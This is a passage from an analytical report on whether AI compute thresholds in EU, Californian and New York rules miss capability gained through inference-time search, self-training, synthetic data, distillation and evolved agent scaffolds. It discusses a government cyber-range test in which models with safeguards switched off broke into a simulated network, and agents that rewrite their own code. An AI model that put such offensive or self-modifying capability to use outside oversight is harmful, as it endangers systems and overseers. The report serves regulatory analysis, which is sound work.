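Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), bases the 0.7 rule on a range from Villalobos and Atkinson, in which ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. The range therefore doesn't independently confirm the early estimates. Ruiloba Portilla used separate data and found a 14-fold difference in tokens on a graduate-level science test. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23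 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models in the next higher compute band.

The table gives the main results in a common form. The second column is the inference compute needed on the same task to offset the cut in training compute.

| Study and task | Extra inference needed | Where the trade weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: Hex | 15 times, for a tenfold cut | Each network gains less as its search tree grows |
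| Villalobos and Atkinson: repeated sampling with filtering | About 30 times, for a tenfold cut | After about one order of magnitude per technique |
| Snell and colleagues: easier competition mathematics | About 18 times, for a 14-fold cut | On questions the smaller model almost never solves |
| Brown and colleagues: machine-checked proofs | None, for a cut of about ninefold | On other tasks, such as competitive programming |
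| Ruiloba Portilla: graduate-level science | 14 times the tokens, for a tenfold cut | Past a certain number of tokens, where scores level off |

The rates are surprisingly close for such different tasks, apart from the proofs. At these rates, a company with one important problem would also need little additional inference compute compared with what it saves on training. Suppose a normal answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP and search multiplies that by 25. Training with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the additional inference on almost two billion problems.

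### Where search levels off

According to Epoch AI, inference compute can replace training compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. Without this limit, a training-compute threshold would mean little for checkable tasks. Developers can remove some causes of the diminishing returns more easily than others.

One reason the gains from search level off is a weak verifier. Brown and colleagues found that selecting answers by voting or with scoring models stopped improving results after roughly 100 attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers. A better verifier would identify those answers without any new training of the model that wrote them. The gains can therefore resume suddenly, for instance when someone translates a type of problem into a language that a proof checker can read.

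The second reason is that a search solves the easy problems early, and those that remain have ever smaller values of p. *More Bang for the Buck* reports that the share of unsolved problems falls roughly in proportion to k^−α, with α = 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and α = 0.12 for the DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite. More attempts keep reducing the failures, but each halving takes about 8 times as many attempts in the first case and over 300 times as many in the second.

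Two models with the same average score on a single try can gain very different amounts from search. Suppose both score 1% on a benchmark, but the first has a 1% chance of solving every problem, while the second has a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With a hundred tries per problem, the first would solve 63% of the benchmark and the second 43%. The second could not solve more than half with any number of tries.

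Some models may be too small to solve certain problems. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues in which models below a critical size couldn't learn the rare, complex tasks in their data, however much data they saw, because common tasks used up their capacity. If that holds for large language models, developers can't keep shrinking a model and sampling more indefinitely, although Roberts and colleagues' results alone would suggest they could.

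These limits can change even when training compute stays the same. Long reasoning has already raised them. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that a model without it would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on science and mathematics tests. Teams of agents that build on each other's results may raise the limits further. The formula for independent tries doesn't apply to these teams, because an agent that starts from a proved lemma has a higher chance of success, p, than one that starts from nothing.

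### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's search for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 used a very large team of agents. The earlier estimate of its compute was based on the reported number of tokens. An estimate based on the running time gives nearly the same result, assuming that each agent wrote 50 tokens a second and that the model again had 100 billion active parameters, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

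10,000 agents × 88 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 tokens

1.6 × 10^11 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.3% of the European threshold of 10^25. The reported count of 130 billion output tokens implies an average of 41 tokens a second, so the assumed speed is reasonable. The model's size can't be checked in a similar way. With a trillion active parameters, the search would have taken about 3% of the threshold. If the agents also read ten tokens for every one they wrote, and the system processed all of them from scratch, the share would be about 35%.

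Company executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, which seems too high for so little arithmetic. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at $7 million. At the same rental price, 3 × 10^22 operations would cost about $20,000. But chips usually reach a much smaller share of their peak speed when generating text one token at a time than in training, so each operation costs more. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost about $2 million. The higher cost could also mean that the model is bigger than assumed.

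Caparelli Piochi writes that the inference compute of AI agents can "far exceed" the model's training budget, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. That may be true of a whole service but is very unlikely for one task. The poster gives DeepSeek-R1's training compute as 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a task with 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each would take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, almost five million times less. The Navier–Stokes search was far larger than any ordinary task, but it probably still used less compute than training its underlying model did.

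However, the search doesn't show how much training compute inference-time search can replace. It was one success by one strong model with one design. Separating the effect of the search from that of the model would require testing a weaker model with the same 10,000 agents, or OpenAI's model with only one. Proofs are also the kind of task that suits search best, since a program can check them exactly.

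### The UK's cyber ranges

A December 2026 test of hacking ability came closer to a comparison because two generations of models faced the same task. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Unlike the institute's earlier range, it had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

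GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The test changed the model but didn't measure what more search would have done for the old one, so it doesn't show that a better base model matters and search doesn't. Suppose the institute had also given 12 attempts to GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also verify success reliably, because gaining access proves that the attack worked. This argument is weaker against real defenders, who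 could notice failed attempts and close the gaps.

Search may also explain part of the newer models' success. Five hours of planning, trying and correcting is a long sequential search, and training can teach a model to use such a search well. OpenAI changed the model's knowledge and its ability to search at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

On its earlier range, The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute plotted the number of attack steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used, up to 100 million, so the models can be compared at equal token use. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, so additional tokens had not closed the gap between them. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP to generate 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the compute in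 a frontier training run. The test therefore provides little evidence about searches on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run.

Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who needs to get in only once, a model that succeeds three times in ten is almost as useful as one that succeeds every time, because it needs only a few more runs.

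### An experiment to settle the rate

A controlled experiment would need a family of models that differ only in training compute. A laboratory could train four, with 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, using the same data mix and architecture and proportionate post-training. Each model would attempt the same unpublished problems with inference budgets rising in tenfold steps, from one attempt to the equivalent of a million. These budgets would include the compute used by verifiers and any model that coordinates the search.

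The problems should include some that the smallest model never solves in a million attempts, because findings so far conflict most on those. Each model should search in several ways, including as a team, since a method tuned for the largest model could make the others look worse than they are. The laboratory would also have to repeat the runs with an exact checker, with a fallible judge and with no verifier, because a weak verifier's failures could otherwise be mistaken for the model's.

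At Heim and Koessler's rental price, training the four models would cost about $8 million, most of it for the largest. The searches would add little to that. If the largest model has 100 billion active parameters and generates 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts at each of 100 problems would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of its training compute.

For each task, the laboratory could then draw lines through the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same success rate. If a line became vertical after training compute fell tenfold, more search could not replace any more training on that task, and a threshold ten times lower would account for the effect of search. If the lines kept their slope across all three orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could, with enough search, match one trained with 10^25. A threshold low enough to include that model would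 also cover models that nobody now considers a systemic risk.

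## Does capability from self-generated data enter the count?

When a developer trains a model on the results of a search, the model may learn to do in one attempt what used to take hundreds of attempts. The European guidelines count the compute that generated private training data, but usually not the compute used to train the model that generated the data. A company can therefore train a long series of models, each learning from data generated by the one before, while every model stays below the threshold.

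### The self-training loop

In the self-training loop, a model generates attempts at a set of problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The improved model then generates the next batch.

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, ran this loop about 1,160 times, with 25,000 games in each round, according to Ord. Assuming 200 moves a game, the per-move figures from Erben and colleagues imply that self-play took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the weight updates about 6 × 10^20. A rule that counted only the updates would have included about 0.2% of that compute.

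In 2025, DeepSeek applied the loop to a language model called R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1. The model attempted problems with checkable answers and received a reward for each correct one. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, according to an essay published by Epoch AI.

The usual algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an "advantage":

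advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 attempts per group, only 1.6% of its groups contain a success. The number of attempts therefore determines which problems the model can learn from, as well as how much data it generates.

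People still chose R1-Zero's problems. In Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, the model also invents its own programming tasks, and both the tasks and the answers are checked by running code. According to Epoch AI, the developers of the language model Kimi K2 had models generate whole training environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Cai and colleagues re-measure what the model can solve before each of three rounds of training, then choose problems that match its current ability.

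### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with the compute used for reinforcement learning. The share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the researchers' best recipe. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% of the possible gain to 90%, and another ninefold increase adds only the remaining 10%. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the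 second half.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and training with longer answers also raised it. Llama 4 Scout, the larger of the study's two models, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This supports the case for compute thresholds, because it suggests that self-training adds most to models that were already strong.

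But each curve describes one model and a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show where a loop would stop if the developer kept supplying harder problems. The runs were also small compared with legal thresholds. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 GPU-hours would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the European threshold.

Evidence from commercial models conflicts on how much this training improves performance. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. o1 scored 77% on a graduate-level science test, up from GPT-4o's 48%, although part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Ord reports that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on the later training of Grok 4 without a significant improvement in performance, and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier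 models. One reason is that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Both results could fit the S-shaped curve if o1 was on its steep part and Grok 4 was near the ceiling.

Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, while Khatri and colleagues estimate 3.75%. The lower figure is probably more accurate because it comes from DeepSeek's count of 100,000 GPU-hours. By either estimate, the compute for the reinforcement learning that raised the competition score sevenfold was smaller than the 30% error the European Commission accepts in a provider's estimate.

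### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve a problem on a single try. To test whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't before, researchers give the model many attempts at the same problems before and after the training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) did better with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training selects reasoning the base model could already produce, and often narrows its range.

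Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

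The replies rely partly on longer training. In another experiment in the same paper, training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

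Other replies come from studies of agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the base model 77. The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that it solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Their comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence, because a copy of the model that learned from expert demonstrations on the same training problems solved only 73.

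*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in an agent that searches for and combines information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. However, Yue and colleagues often saw base models catch up only after many more than 16 attempts, so this comparison may not show whether the base model would eventually catch up.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation for the disagreement, because they controlled everything their models had seen. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, then applied reinforcement learning at different difficulties. On problems in the original range, the training improved single attempts but not the rate of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts.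 Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could occasionally solve, raised the 128-attempt rate on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on problems far beyond the model's reach didn't reliably help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar view as the current consensus. The experiment was tiny, with about 6 × 10^18 FLOP of pretraining per model.

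The results from Cai and colleagues fit this explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the success rate over 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When they first showed the model a few worked solutions to problems at the limit of its ability, the rate rose 9.8 points above the base model's. They used only 20 of these problems per round, but a teacher model wrote the solutions, so the gain didn't come purely from self-generated data.

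For a compute threshold, better reliability can matter as much as a new ability. If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries, a user needs about 300 tries and a verifier to be fairly sure of getting a usable answer. If training raises the rate to 90%, one try is usually enough and the user may not need a verifier. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable matters more for what a regulator can infer from pretraining. If it only improves reliability, an evaluator can find the model's limits by sampling the base model heavily, but if each round of training moves those limits, the evaluator has to test again after every round.

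### A model 3% over the line

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on the best tenth:

pretraining: 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

generating rollouts: 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

training on a tenth of them: 6 × 10^11 × 0.5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. Without the compute used to generate rollouts, it would be 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines count that compute, including the compute for the nine tenths of rollouts that the company discards, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If every figure were ten times larger, the same question would arise at California's threshold, where the statute doesn't settle whether generating data in advance counts.

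The more selective the developer is about which generated data it trains on, the larger the share of the loop's compute that goes into generation. If it trains once on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, generation takes 1 / (1 + 3f) of the loop's compute. That is 25% if it keeps everything, 77% if it keeps a tenth and 97% if it keeps a hundredth. Fewer attempts succeed on harder problems, so a rule that left out generation would miss the largest share of compute in the searches that find the rarest solutions.

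Under the criteria that Erben and colleagues propose, these rollouts count if the model generated them during reinforcement learning. If the company generated and filtered the same tokens beforehand, as a reusable dataset, the criteria exclude the compute used to generate them, and the total falls to 9.3 × 10^24. One of their reasons is that the compute behind each example varies too much to attribute, since a developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred. But a regulator could learn from that variation how much search the developer needed to find each example.

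Checking the rollouts could use another 10^24 FLOP if a verifier of the same size reads each one once, and the guidelines are unclear about whether that counts. Measurement error is also a problem. A company that includes every stage but underestimates the total by 5%, well within the permitted error, would report 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the 20% exemption that Erben and colleagues propose, the company also wouldn't have to track the loop in detail, because generating the rollouts and training on them make up only 13% of the total.

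### Data from other models

Compute is harder to count when another company's model generates the data. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, much of it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and do not limit this to the developer's own machines, so compute used at another company appears to count.

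A developer that buys synthetic data may have no way to calculate the compute used to generate it. Suppose it buys 1 trillion tokens from a company that keeps its model's size secret. Generating them took 10^23 FLOP if the model has 50 billion active parameters, or 10^24 FLOP if it has 500 billion. This tenfold range is far wider than the 30% error the Commission allows. Leaving out purchased data would make reporting easier, but it would treat a company that generates its own data more strictly than one that buys it. Erben and colleagues want to avoid that difference, and they also cite a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed, as an example of compute that nobody could attribute reliably.

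With public data, by contrast, the developer may know the compute exactly and still not have to count it. If the company in the worked example generated its 5 trillion tokens in advance and published them, its counted compute would apparently fall to 9.3 × 10^24. The model would be just as capable, and competitors could train on the same data.

The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a distillation teacher but not the compute used to run it. Running the teacher takes far more compute when the student learns from its full probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text, because the teacher then has to process every token the student trains on. In the earlier distillation example, a teacher with 200 billion parameters wrote 1 trillion tokens of text, and the student's total was 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher instead processed all 20 trillion of the student's training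 tokens, running it would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the most natural reading of the general rule, that compute counts, which would bring the student's total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a lawyers' commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. This fits poorly with the annex, which excludes the compute used to train the original model. But other parts of the guidelines give it some support. They treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as a technique that makes the boundaries less clear. On that view, a model distilled from the same company's systemic-risk model could also have systemic-risk status, whatever its own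 compute total, though the guidelines don't say so directly.

### Successive generations

Ord notes that a company can run the loop over several generations either by continuing to train the same model or by training a new model to reproduce what the previous one achieved with search. The resulting abilities may be similar, but the amount of training compute that legally counts toward the threshold differs.

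If each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, the compute used to produce those weights still counts. One phrase in the guidelines' annex complicates this by excluding the compute used to train a distillation parent, even when parent and student are the same model. But the annex also counts all compute that directly updates a model's weights, and it would make little sense for a round of self-distillation to remove earlier training from the count.

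When a model is trained from scratch, the only compute from earlier models that counts toward its total is the compute that generated its private training data. Suppose the first model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For each later model, the company uses 10^24 FLOP to generate data and 3 × 10^23 to train on it. If it starts from scratch each time, it also spends another 5 × 10^24 on pretraining. The table gives the latest model's total in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

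| Generation | Weights carried over | Fresh model, current guidelines | Fresh model, if all earlier compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1st successor | 6.3 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 4th successor | 10.2 | 6.3 | 30.2 |
| 10th successor | 18.0 | 6.3 | 68.0 |

If the company carries the weights over, the model crosses the threshold in the fourth round. If it trains a fresh model each time, no generation crosses the threshold, although by the tenth successor the company has used 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the whole series. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the extra pretraining would cost about $3.5 million per generation. A large company could easily afford that to stay below the threshold, and might have technical reasons to start afresh anyway.

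Making every model inherit all its predecessors' compute would close this gap but create other problems. Totals could only rise, so even a small, weak model would exceed the threshold if it learned from a few pages of a frontier model's output. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and developers can't trace it all. Full inheritance would also overstate ability once gains from the loop level off. The tenth successor might be barely better than the fourth but have a total more than twice as high.

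A narrower rule could apply only to models from the same company, and only when an earlier model's outputs made up a substantial part of the training data. It would need records of where the data came from, and a company could avoid it by buying data from a partner. The distillation rule in the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act wouldn't cover the series of fresh models in the table, because none of the parent models exceeds the European threshold, let alone New York's.

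## Population-based search and gains held outside the model

Training a new model for each generation costs millions of dollars each time. Population-based search can improve a system for much less by changing the programs a model writes, or the scaffold around it, while the weights stay frozen. The improvement is then in the code, which is easy to copy.

### The archive algorithm

Most systems repeat the same loop:

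1. Start an archive with one working program and its score.
2. Choose a parent from the archive, often with a few other programs as inspiration.
3. Have a language model propose a change to the parent.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store it if it is good or different enough, then return to step 2.

The systems differ most in how they choose parents and what they store. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system, combines two older ideas. It keeps the best program of each type, with types defined by features such as length or complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. It also evolves several separate populations, or islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

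In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the programs are coding agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, choose parents with a probability proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents already descended directly from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick the weaker agent.

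Picking weaker candidates can help because some improvements need several changes, and the first may make the program worse. A search that edits only its best program would discard that first change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. The full system reached 50.0% on a software-repair benchmark, compared with 39.7% for a version that always edited the best agent and 23.0% for one that always edited the latest. But the full run cost about $22,000 and the latest-only run about $10,000, so part of the difference between them may come from the extra spending.

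Searches that keep an archive of past programs can do worse than simpler methods given the same number of tokens. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared eight searches on 40 programming-contest problems, with 600,000 tokens per problem. One simple method wrote a program, revised it for a few turns and then started over. It scored 1,560 points, 158 more than the researchers' version of ShinkaEvolve, which uses an archive. Archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so it tested only 27 programs per problem, compared with 54 for the simple method.

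These searches were short, costing about $4 per problem, and ShinkaEvolve was still improving when they ended. An archive may be worth using only in longer searches, after simple revision has stopped helping. The evidence that building on earlier programs helps is much stronger than the evidence that those programs need to be varied.

### From FunSearch to agents that rewrite themselves

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from small language models, and larger models did not improve its results. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines with thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A training-compute threshold would have had little bearing on FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve's results depend partly on the kind of model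 that such thresholds are meant to cover.

| System | Frozen | Changed | Candidates | Cost or estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Programs for a given problem | Thousands | About 2 × 10^19 FLOP, without testing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The coding agent's own code | 80 | $22,000, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| ShinkaEvolve, packing circles | A pool of commercial models | A packing program | 150 | About 7 × 10^17 FLOP, without testing |
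| AIDE² | Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 | A research agent's code | 99 | Eight days |

The FLOP figures are rough and assume models with 100 billion active parameters. The figures for AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve also assume 22,000 tokens per program, the amount that Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve needed, and the AlphaEvolve figure assumes 5,000 programs. The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine assumes an average price of $3 per million tokens.

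Testing candidates can take far more compute than writing them. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to test one candidate. If 5,000 tests each took 100 hours on an H100 chip at 50% utilisation, they would use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% of the European threshold. But many tests take only seconds, and the system can drop weak candidates early.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. A follow-up, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), extended the work to 67 problems. People still did much of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out how to specify problems so that AlphaEvolve would reach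 valid solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a bare agent that had only two tools. OpenHands, an agent that people had built around the same model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The search therefore automatically reached roughly the level that human engineers had already reached with that model.

The 50% score also belongs to the best of 80 agents and was measured on the same tasks used to select it, which tends to inflate a result. On Polyglot, a second programming benchmark, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both.

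Later systems try to get more from each candidate. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) compares each new program's code with earlier programs and asks a model to judge any that look nearly identical, so the search doesn't waste tests on copies. With 150 candidates, it beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles into a square. Two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine save effort in other ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how good an agent's descendants will be (described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), and the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) learns more from test runs it already has.

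AIDE² provides stronger evidence that such gains are general. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another and kept a change only if it improved results on data hidden from the agent being rewritten. They accepted seven of 99 proposals, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Their company's own agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the best evolved agent matched or beat the human-built one. AIDE² always edits the best agent so far, so repeated gains don't require choosing varied parents.

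Other systems also let the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved such a procedure on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and found that it also helped produce agents that grade mathematics solutions. They say the results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit itself but has so far made discoveries only in its unmodified form.

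### A solved problem

A population search can produce a solution to a problem, a better scaffold or a new trained model. Anyone with a copy of a solution can use it. For example, people can use AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices without access to AlphaEvolve or Gemini. A regulator has no reason to care about a better way to pack circles, but would care about a working attack on widely used software, even if the system that found it could never find another.

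Solutions that make AI development cheaper are a less obvious concern. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the matrix calculations used in training Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%. Training does the same arithmetic in less time, so the model's counted training compute stays the same while its cost falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, so a 1% saving would be about $70,000. The saving is small for one run, but the developer can reuse the solution in every later run.

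### A better scaffold

A scaffold matters more to a regulator than most single solutions, because it can raise success on tasks that were not used in the search. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. An agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

Scaffolds, or harnesses, can also work with models other than the one used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with the agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% with the starting agent. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the agent they evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models by less than 1.5 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's large gain may be partly because the starting agent limited its score, since it did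 no better with that agent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Later studies mostly find moderate gains. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) moved another GPT-5.4 scaffold to five models and found gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold built with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 9.8 points on average.

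A scaffold optimised with one model often improves a weaker model too. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports that a scaffold optimised with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6% on a test of general-purpose agents. In *HarnessNet* (2026), two small open models failed most tasks in a simulated household without a scaffold, but solved 68.8% and 49.5% with one evolved on a third small model. The *MemoHarness* result for GLM-5, an open-weight model, is the most relevant to a compute threshold. GLM-5's score rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, slightly above the 72.2% that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored before the search. However, GPT-5.3-Codex reached 80.6% with the new scaffold, so the stronger model kept a lead when both used it.

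A scaffold built for one model can make another perform worse. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of agents for defensive software security, one such scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points but raised Gemma-4-31B's by 24.5 points, apparently because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. A scaffold built for Gemma itself raised its success rate by 32.2 points, and building one took only a few hundred practice attempts. Someone with a weaker model can therefore get part of the gain by copying a scaffold, or more of it by running a fairly small search.

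Evolved scaffolds aren't always better than human-built ones. *TransHarness* (2026) cites a test in which an evolved version of a simple scaffold performed worse than OpenCode, a mature coding agent, when both used the same model. The law treats evolved and human-built scaffolds alike, and a regulator who looked only at evolved ones would miss human-built ones that add just as much ability.

A strong model can also improve a weaker model's performance by writing its scaffold. In AIDE², an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the code of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. The effect resembles distillation, except that nobody trains the weaker model. A developer could use a covered model to write a scaffold for an uncovered one without increasing the uncovered model's training compute.

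### A trained model chosen from a population

The main systems described here search over code and leave their language models unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its training script and produce a new model, but they left this for future work because of the compute it would need. Training 80 candidates with 10^25 FLOP each would cost about $560 million at Heim and Koessler's price, compared with $22,000 for testing 80 versions of a coding agent. Populations of small models, or of lightly modified copies of one large model, would cost much less to train.

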